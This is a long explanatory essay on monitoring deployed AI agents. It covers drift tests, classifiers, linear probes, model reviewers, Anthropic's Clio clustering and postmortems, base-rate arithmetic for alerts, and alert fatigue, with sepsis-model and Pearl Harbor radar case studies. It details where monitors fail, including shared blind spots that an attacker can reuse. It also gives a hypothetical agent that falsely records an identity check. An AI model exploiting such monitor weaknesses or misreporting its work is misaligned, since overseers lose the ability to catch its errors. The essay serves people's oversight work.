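When a request fails, the other system returns an error, but no error message appears when the agent accepts a forgery. The correct answer for a case, which machine learning calls its label, often comes late or not at all in live use. The bank can therefore see a change in its applicants the same day but may still not know whether its agent has become less accurate.

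How unusual the documents look doesn't reliably indicate how accurate the agent is. A large employer may redesign its payslips, which changes thousands of documents without affecting the agent's accuracy. Forgers may also buy a better template, which makes their documents look more normal and leads the agent to get more of them wrong.

Some methods estimate accuracy without new labels, but each assumes that something has stayed the same. One method is to reweight old results. Suppose an earlier check found that the bank's agent errs on 1% of salaried applicants and 4% of self-employed ones. If 80% of applicants are salaried, the overall error rate is 1.6%. If the salaried share falls to 60%, the estimate rises to 2.2%. This assumes that the error rate within each group has not changed.

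Another method estimates accuracy from the system's own confidence. Some systems attach a probability to each decision. If the probabilities are calibrated, nine in ten decisions marked 90% are correct, and the average probability estimates the system's accuracy. With 1,500 decisions at 98% and 500 at 90%, the estimate is 96%. If harder cases arrive and the split becomes 1,000 and 1,000, it falls to 94%. This works only while the probabilities remain calibrated on the new cases.

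The better template breaks both assumptions. Say it raises the error rate among salaried applicants from 1% to 5%, while the mix of applicants and the agent's confidence stay the same. The true overall rate is now 4.8%, but the reweighted estimate is still 1.6% and the average confidence has not changed. A better formula based on the same information would not help, because that information is the same before and after the change. These estimates are useful when the mix of cases changes, but the bank needs some fresh labels to measure the effect of a change in how the agent handles a given kind of case.

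Labels are expensive, so Dolin and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, call for research into methods that need fewer of them. The bank could, for instance, check a larger fraction of the self-employed files, where errors are more common, and correct for this oversampling when it computes the overall error rate. It should still check some files at random from every group, because the new template appears where nobody expected errors.

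### Classifiers

A classifier examines a single case, such as a user's message or the model's answer, whereas a drift test examines a population of cases. The classifier computes a score for how likely the case is to be forbidden or faulty. Developers train it on many examples that people have labelled. A classifier on inputs can block a request before the model answers, and one on outputs can withhold an answer.

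A classifier's builders don't need to know why the monitored model fails, but they must have seen the failure or a similar one. Even then, the classifier may learn a feature that merely tends to occur in the bad cases. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors in the safety classifiers that Anthropic runs on its chatbot, Claude. They had a language model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. They then grouped the conversations by subject and compared each group's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across groups.

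The disagreements were more informative than the correlation. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because the personal details in a CV make the request resemble an attempt to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security, and statistics for fights with monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules also forbid. They flagged 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

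Claude may have refused the request in a missed conversation, so a miss does not mean that the user obtained anything harmful. The comparison also treats the language model's grades as correct, so it cannot find mistakes that the grader and the classifiers share. It can therefore show where to look for classifier errors, but it does not give the classifiers' error rate.

#### Classifiers on activations

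A classifier can also read the model's internal activations. The usual tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations at some layer, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. To build the detector, the bank would run payslips known to be genuine or forged through the model, store the activations, and fit w and b so that p is high for the forgeries. The model computes the activations anyway, so the detector adds little computation.

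A probe on a model with 8,192 numbers per layer has 8,192 weights to adjust. With only 500 example payslips, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe can detect forgeries. The bank has to test it on payslips left out of training, preferably with forgeries from forgers who contributed none of the training examples, because the probe may have learned only to recognise a typeface that one gang uses.

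Operators can use a probe without understanding how the model works, but they need access to the model's internals. The probe finds a pattern that accompanies forged payslips, but doesn't show whether the model uses that pattern when it decides. Because the probe relies only on this correlation, it is reliable only for the version of the model it was fitted to. An update may change what information the same positions carry, in which case the probe will still produce probabilities, but they will be meaningless until someone refits it.

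### A second model as reviewer

Some failures are visible only when several steps are read together. Suppose the agent asks the identity service about a client, receives no reply, and writes in the file that it has verified the client's identity. Each step looks ordinary on its own, but a reviewer that reads the whole session can notice that the agent recorded a verification after receiving no reply.

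The reviewer is a language model that reads the transcript, including the agent's requests to other systems and the replies, and written instructions on what to look for. It returns a grade, for example from 1 (nothing unusual) to 5 (stop the agent), and usually a short explanation. The bank can send transcripts graded 4 or 5 to a person. Tamkin and colleagues used a simple reviewer of this type to produce their concern score. Because the instructions are ordinary prose, the bank can add a newly discovered failure to them in an afternoon, whereas a classifier would need new training examples.

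The weakness is that the result depends on the question's wording. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in a pilot programme that let three outside research groups each study roughly 250,000 conversations without reading them. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher receives only categories and percentages. A badly worded question can miscategorise conversations, and the error is hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read them. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations they could read. But people use the chatbots in WildChat more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

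The bank is in a better position, since its staff are allowed to read the files. Its instructions to a reviewer might include the question "Did the agent verify the client's identity?" The reviewer could answer yes just because the agent wrote that it had. Replacing it with "Did the identity service return a match?" directs the reviewer to the service's reply. Staff will find such problems only if they grade some of the same sessions themselves and compare their grades with the reviewer's. They should use the bank's own sessions, because data from elsewhere can mislead them, as WildChat misled the researchers.

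Agreement with known outcomes can also be weaker than it appears. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and took part in the pilot, compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take with times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. This is encouraging for ranking tasks, but estimates that were all twice the true time would correlate perfectly. Likewise, a reviewer that grades every file one point too low may rank the files correctly and still keep most of the serious ones below the bank's cut-off.

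### Clustering conversations to find what nobody specified

Classifiers and reviewers look for what someone has described or labelled. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody thought to ask about (Tamkin et al.).

First, a language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Another program turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups settle. A language model writes a title and description for each group from a sample of its members and arranges the groups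 into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad group such as "writing assistance" and work down to much narrower ones. The analyst explores the groups on a map, which can also show how fast each group is growing or how often the safety classifiers flagged its conversations.

To test this, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned them to the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations change topic more often than artificial ones, so accuracy may be lower on ordinary traffic.

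Clio's best results came from finding behaviour that no single conversation reveals. It found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules on its own. When staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated network generating spam and removed it. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic also ran Clio after October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer desktop. Anthropic could not list in advance everything people might do with that model.

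Clio cannot find a rare event, because a single conversation, however serious, does not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. K-means also puts an odd conversation into the nearest group even when it fits badly, and the group's title then describes most of its conversations but not the odd one. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a group alone.

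Privacy protection also removes some of the signal. Clio's ordinary version discards groups with too few accounts and has a model delete any group whose description contains private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both steps and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a group to particular accounts. The bank would face the same choice. If a fraud ring uses one invented employer on 40 payslips, summaries that include the employer's name could bring those files together among the month's 60,000, but summaries without names probably would not.

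The bank should not count on Anthropic to do this. The published results cover individual users of the chatbot. The safety investigations also cover some traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, but exclude certain customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data.

### Three faults that the evaluations missed

Companies rarely publish details of how these methods perform together on a real fault. One exception is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which explains why Claude gave worse answers for some weeks in August and September of that year. The model's weights had not changed. The faults were in the surrounding software, so Anthropic's engineers could in principle explain all of them, but doing so took weeks.

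On 5 August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly began sending some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a user whose first message went to the wrong one kept getting poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

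On 25 August a faulty setting on one type of chip caused Claude to pick words that should almost never appear. It might put Thai characters in the middle of an answer to an English question, or write code with obvious errors. Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's first notice about this period, which listed 56.5 hours of trouble with the model Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4 had the problem until 2 September.

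The third fault also dates from 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). When Claude writes, it computes a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random from the more probable ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. The shortcut used to find the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

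Users had started to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. CUSUM is designed to detect small, lasting rises like this one. It is difficult to apply to complaints, though, because their normal rate changes with every new release and online discussion.

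Anthropic's own tests did not show the drop that users reported. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final answer records a success. Another is that noise in the results can hide a small drop. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, of which Claude normally passes 80%. Chance alone moves the result by about 1.8 points. If a fault reaches 0.8% of requests and halves their chance of success, the pass rate falls by about 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If the fault reached 16% of requests, the pass rate would fall by 6.4 points, which the test should catch if it runs on the same servers as customers' requests.

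The investigators also had trouble getting the examples they needed, because Anthropic protects users by restricting when its engineers may read conversations not submitted as feedback. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to any one cause. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

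Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix on Amazon's cloud service took until 18 September. It withdrew the third change from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September after further user reports. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the matter as resolved on 17 September. Anthropic then replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation that runs slightly slower, and added a test for unexpected characters before each release. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the live system and build better tools for investigating user reports.

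Somebody could have written the test for stray characters before the fault occurred, because it requires only knowing what normal output looks like. A rule that compares the length of a request with the type of server would have easily caught the routing error, but only an engineer who knew that there were two types and thought they might get mixed up could have written it. A customer such as the bank could not have written that rule, but it could have sent the same 200 old applications through its agent every night, each as a new conversation, and kept a CUSUM of the number of changed decisions. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, one or two of the 200 would have gone to the wrong servers on a typical night, rising to about 32 with 16% misrouted.

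### The same difficulty in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another such account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers three changes to its programming tool in March and April 2026. As before, users noticed the problems first, and neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of the tool initially reproduced them.

The first change was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which the company judged acceptable for the gain in speed. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A better detector would not have helped, because the tests had measured the loss and people had misjudged how much it mattered.

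The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Reviews by people and by software missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One of them suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

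The company then had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it received the other repositories needed to understand the change, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, and the people who chose which code to supply already knew about it, although the models had no more information about the outcome than they would have had in March. In daily use, someone would have to supply the right context before anyone knew there was a bug.

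The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction telling Claude to keep its text short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing the instructions line by line, and one test showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It now plans to run the broader set for every change to these instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use exactly the version customers have.

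Anthropic credits the users who sent in reports or posted examples that others could reproduce. Some of them told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Customers who cancel also stop sending reports, so a company that relies on complaints to find faults can lose some of its best detectors while it is still deciding whether the complaints are real.

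## Why most alerts about rare events are false

When harm is rare, a detector that examines every session has to find a few bad ones among many good ones, so even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. A customer complaint, by contrast, comes from someone who has already noticed something wrong.

Suppose the vendor that hosts the bank's agent runs ten million sessions a day across all its customers, and ten of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful, is one in a million. The vendor's classifier flags 90% of harmful sessions (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). On an average day it flags 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is about 0.09%. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing one day's alerts would take about 1,670 hours, which would require more than 200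 people working eight-hour shifts.

### Bayes' rule for alerts

Write p for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Out of all sessions, a share p·s is harmful and flagged, and a share (1−p)·f is harmless and flagged. Bayes' rule gives the precision:

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1−p)·f)

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged session is harmful are the odds before the alert, p/(1−p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio s/f, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a harmful session than a harmless one. This ratio is 900 for the vendor's classifier, so an alert is strong evidence of harm. But if the odds before the alert are one in a million, the odds after it are still only about one in 1,100.

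Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all ten harmful sessions would still have a precision of only 0.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to 0.9%. The rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million for half of the alerts to be real. To confirm such a rate by the rule of three, the vendor would have to run the classifier on about 3.3 million sessions known to be harmless and see no false alerts.

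People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge figures like these, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the point to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical small office network that writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, its precision would still be 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion.

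Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve. He also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would write more log records while attacks would probably not increase as quickly. He believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such unreliable alarms. He based this on studies of industrial control rooms, since nobody had tested it in computer security.

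### Adding a second check

The vendor could pass the classifier's alerts to a model reviewer that reads the whole session. Suppose the reviewer flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. About 8 true and 100 false alerts remain, which people can review in 18 hours. Precision rises to 7.5%, but 81% of harmful sessions now reach a person, down from 90%.

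Independence is a strong assumption. It requires that the reviewer be no more likely to flag a harmless session that the classifier flagged than one it didn't. But both may flag a harmless lesson on computer security. If the reviewer flags half of the classifier's false alerts, most of the gain disappears.

| Checks | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
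| Classifier alone | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,670 |
| With an independent reviewer | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 18 |
| With a reviewer that flags half of the classifier's false alerts | 8.1 | 5,000 | 0.16% | 835 |

Shared blind spots for harmful sessions, by contrast, slightly increase the number of true alerts when both checks must agree, from 8.1 to as many as 9, because the reviewer discards fewer of the harmful sessions that the classifier caught. They do damage when the vendor relies on one check to catch what the other misses. If either check could raise an alert, two independent checks would miss 1% of harmful sessions, but two with identical blind spots would miss 10%, the same as one check alone. An attacker who finds wording that both checks miss can also reuse it, and they will catch none of the sessions in which he does.

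Checks tend to share errors when their builders used the same labelled examples or the same underlying model, or when the reviewer can see the classifier's verdict. The vendor can test for this by running the reviewer on a few hundred alerts that people have found to be false. A reviewer that flags 1% of ordinary sessions but 50% of these false alerts is not independent of the classifier, and a test on ordinary sessions alone would not reveal this.

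Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. The benefit of waiting also depends on whether successive false alerts are independent, because someone whose honest work resembles an attack will probably trigger the detector again.

### Where to set the threshold

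Signal detection theory distinguishes how far apart a detector's scores for harmful and harmless cases lie, measured by d′ ("d-prime"), from the threshold score at which the detector raises an alert. Only a larger d′ can reduce misses and false alerts at the same time.

The best threshold follows from the odds. Let L be the likelihood ratio for a session's score: how much more common that score is among harmful sessions than among harmless ones. The odds that the session is harmful are then L × p/(1−p). Flagging is worthwhile when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alert. Rearranged, the rule is to flag when

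L > ((1−p)/p) × (cost of a false alert / cost of a miss)

If p is one in a million and a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alert, the ratio needed is 10. A session exactly at that threshold has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, but under the rule it is still worth reviewing. So low precision alone does not prove that the threshold is too low.

Suppose the scores of the vendor's harmful and harmless sessions form two bell curves of equal width. Given the classifier's error rates, the centers of the curves are then about 4.4 standard deviations apart. At the current threshold, L is about 52, much less than 900, because 900 is an average that includes the most suspicious sessions. The table shows how the best threshold depends on how much harm a miss causes.

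| Threshold | L at the threshold | True alerts a day | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current setting | 52 | 9.0 | 10,000 |
| Best if a miss costs 100,000 false alerts | 10 | 9.5 | 33,000 |
| Best if a miss costs 10,000 false alerts | 100 | 8.7 | 6,000 |

A tenfold error in the cost ratio changes the recommended workload more than fivefold, and a tenfold error in p changes L by the same amount.

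#### Why the operator can estimate neither p nor the costs

An operator who does not understand the system is likely to make errors this large. If reviewers confirm nine harmful sessions a day, the monitor may be catching nine out of 10, a sensitivity of 90%, or nine out of 90, a sensitivity of 10%. The operator cannot tell which from the alerts. Planting known harmful sessions in the traffic measures sensitivity, but only for the kinds of harm the tester thought of.

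Random checks worked for the bank's forged payslips, which occurred at a rate of 1%, but they are impractical when only one session in a million is harmful. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful session, staff would have to read about three million, which would take 500,000 hours. If they knew how the system fails, they could read far fewer. Suppose all the harm occurs when an outside service is slow, which affects one session in a thousand, or 10,000 a day. One in a thousand of those sessions would be harmful, so reading 3,000 of them would give the same 95% chance. The same classifier, run only on those sessions, would produce 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones each day.

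The cost of a miss also depends on why the agent made the mistake. A forged payslip that slips through costs the bank one bad loan, unless the agent will accept every payslip made from the same template. Staff who cannot explain why the agent accepted the first one do not know whether it will accept the others. A false alert takes up reviewers' time and delays an honest client. It may also make reviewers less attentive to the next alert, an effect that is hard to estimate. An operator without these estimates can rank sessions by score and review as many as its staff can manage, but the size of the staff then determines the threshold.

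### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations with a proprietary detector whose alerts are mostly false. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other data. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Epic said administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. But there was little published evidence of the model's accuracy.

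In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the flagged stays, 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%.

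The false alerts came mainly from the poor ability of Epic's model to distinguish sepsis from other cases, rather than from the rarity of sepsis. The model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of the others, a likelihood ratio of only about two. At the same base rate of 7%, a detector with a ratio of 900 would have had a precision of about 98%. The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sepsis case higher than a randomly chosen other case, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 it says Epic had reported.

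Jercich reports Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had analysed a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

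The 183 patients are a real benefit, although clinicians would have had to deal with about 38 flagged stays for each of them. The argument about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold reduces false alerts, but it can only lower the sensitivity, which was already 33%, and it doesn't change the AUROC. A threshold of 6 was also not unusual. It was within Epic's recommended range, and a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* said that Michigan used it for inpatients and that many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

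Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The study's first author told MedCity News that the model had therefore learned to predict which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, and doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

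#### The second version

These results concern the original version of Epic's model. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations remained on the original. They tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, after each system had retrained it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

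Two other groups ran version 2 without showing its scores to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran a retrained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran Epic's standard copy on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026 preprint).

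| Study | Version | Base rate | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 7% | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2, retrained | 1.8–6.4% | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, retrained | 2.9% | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, standard | 3.3% | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is much better at separating patients with sepsis from those without it, but most of its alerts are still false, and this time the low base rate explains much of this. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Its precision was still lower in Cleveland (20% versus 26%) because only 1.8% of patients there had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. The definition of sepsis also affects precision, because it changes the base rate. At Mass General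 Brigham, precision was 11.4% under the definition common in research and 6.8% under the one used for US hospital quality reporting. The model's AUROC was higher under the quality-reporting definition, but fewer than half as many patients met it.

Precision also depends on what counts as a case. The percentages in the table are calculated per hospital stay, but clinicians see individual alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

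After an alert fires, hospitals often mute further alerts about that patient for some hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because they calculated that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause and found that the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that early false alerts suppress later true ones. Their result comes from one hospital network and a copy of the model without local training, but any hospital that mutes alerts can check its records for true alerts it suppressed.

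None of these studies measured whether the alerts save lives. A US government review of sepsis prediction systems in general, AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, found no demonstrated effect on treatment, length of stay or deaths among adults, and rated the evidence weak.

### What false alerts do to the people who receive them

When frequent alerts wear down their attention, clinicians call it alert fatigue. Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, described a patient whose lung disease caused shortness of breath and a rapid heartbeat, both possible signs of sepsis. In an interview quoted by MedCity News, Habib said that Epic's warning appeared two or three times a day and left the nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient. His account shows that the alerts were a burden, but not whether anyone became less responsive to true ones.

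People answer fewer alarms when many are false. Psychologists have tested this directly and call it the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students computer tasks and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter. The other 10% answered all or none. If alarms look alike and take the same effort to answer, students who match ignore the same share of true alarms as false ones. Answering all or none is then the better strategy according to signal detection theory, because either every alarm is worth answering or none is.

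If the vendor's reviewers behaved like most of these students, they would act on 0.09% of the classifier's alerts and catch one harmful session about every four months. With the independent model reviewer in place, they would act on 7.5% of alerts and catch one about every 40 hours. This extrapolates the finding to rates well below the 25% that Bliss and colleagues tested, and a vendor can require staff to open every alert. Still, the example illustrates how a second check could increase the number of true alerts that somebody acts on, even though it discards a tenth of them.

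Ignoring alerts can also be a sensible use of attention. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with fewer warnings, and their tracking improved.

False alarms may do more harm than other errors. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports two experiments on people watching for road hazards. When 80% of the warning sounds were reliable and the rest came at the wrong time, valid warnings sped up detection by about 0.4 seconds. When the errors included false alarms, the warnings gave no benefit, even at 80% reliability. Hazards were more common in one experiment than in the other, so the false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

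Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), however, found no sign that working air traffic controllers ignored true alerts, or reacted to them more slowly, at centres with more false alerts. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* analysed 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, of which 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts did have more alerts without a response, but controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

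These controllers watched the aircraft themselves and did not depend on the alert to learn of a conflict. A reviewer who sees only a score and a one-line reason is in a position closer to that of the students in the laboratory, so the vendor should give reviewers the session itself. The controllers' alerts were also far more precise than the vendor's. The share of false alerts is much higher elsewhere in aviation. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African airspace to be false. The finding that controllers still respond when 45% of alerts are false may not hold there.

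Reviewers who open every alert can also miss real events, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports an experiment on this tendency. One group of participants was more willing than the control group to report a target, and so reported more that were not there, but the groups did not differ significantly in d′, which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets.

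The vendor could mix known harmful sessions into the queue so that its reviewers see them more often. Adding 20 a day to the 108 alerts that remain after both checks would raise the harmful share from 7.5% to about 22% and add a little over three hours of review. The vendor would also learn how many of the 20 its reviewers miss.

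## How people misread warnings from unfamiliar technology

A reviewer can read a true alert carefully and still decide that nothing is wrong. Suppose the bank's drift test flags a week in which the agent approved three times the usual number of applicants with payslips from one warehouse company. The reviewer knows that warehouses hire before Christmas, so she closes the alert. The increase comes from a gang selling fake payslips with the company's letterhead, a scheme she has never heard of.

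An alert only multiplies the odds a reviewer already gives to a harmful cause. If she has never thought of the cause, those odds are zero, and even an alert with a likelihood ratio of 900 leaves them at zero. People who have worked with a machine for years have seen it fail in many ways and can consider each of those failures when a warning appears. Hardly anyone has that experience with a new technology, so people explain its warnings with something familiar from another part of their work.

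### The echo at Opana

Radar was new to the US Army in Hawaii in 1941. A radar set sends out radio pulses and shows the echoes on a screen, which gives an aircraft's distance and direction but not its nationality. The set at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, had been running for about two weeks when Japanese aircraft attacked the fleet in Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Two privates at Opana had detected the first wave of 183 aircraft about 50 minutes earlier.

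The men involved later testified under oath. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who took the privates' report, answered questions soon after the attack, in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*. The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard* dates from 1944, and the Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr* dates from 1946. The story was famous by then, and Elliott admitted that he could not tell whether he had heard about an expected flight of American bombers that morning or only after the Roberts Commission published its findings.

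On Sundays the station operated from 4 to 7 a.m. It reported to an information centre at Fort Shafter, where plotters marked aircraft on a large board. Shortly before seven, the centre told the two men at Opana that the exercise was over. Their truck to breakfast had not arrived, so they kept the set on to give Elliott, who had less than three months' experience, some practice. At 7:02 an echo appeared about 136 miles to the north. It was the largest Lockard had ever seen, and it looked so much like the set's own outgoing pulse that he suspected a fault. He checked the equipment, found nothing wrong, and decided the echo must be a flight of some sort.

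Elliott wanted to report it, but Lockard at first disagreed because the exercise had ended. After several minutes, Lockard told him to go ahead. Nobody answered the line meant for such reports because the plotters had gone to breakfast. Elliott tried the ordinary telephone line and reached the switchboard operator, who found Tyler.

Lockard testified that he told Tyler the flight's direction, distance and apparent size. He could not give a number because the operators could not count aircraft from an echo, but Tyler's own testimony that he heard of "a large number of aircraft" supports Lockard's account. Tyler answered, "Well, don't worry about it." Lockard, a private talking to an officer, said that he and Elliott had argued as far as they thought "reasonably safe".

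The two men followed the flight until about 7:40, when it was some 20 miles away and echoes from the mountains hid it. The attack began at about 7:55. The men had sent no further positions, and nobody had asked for any. After losing the flight, they took their log back to camp to show it off, because they were proud of having detected something so far away.

#### What Tyler knew

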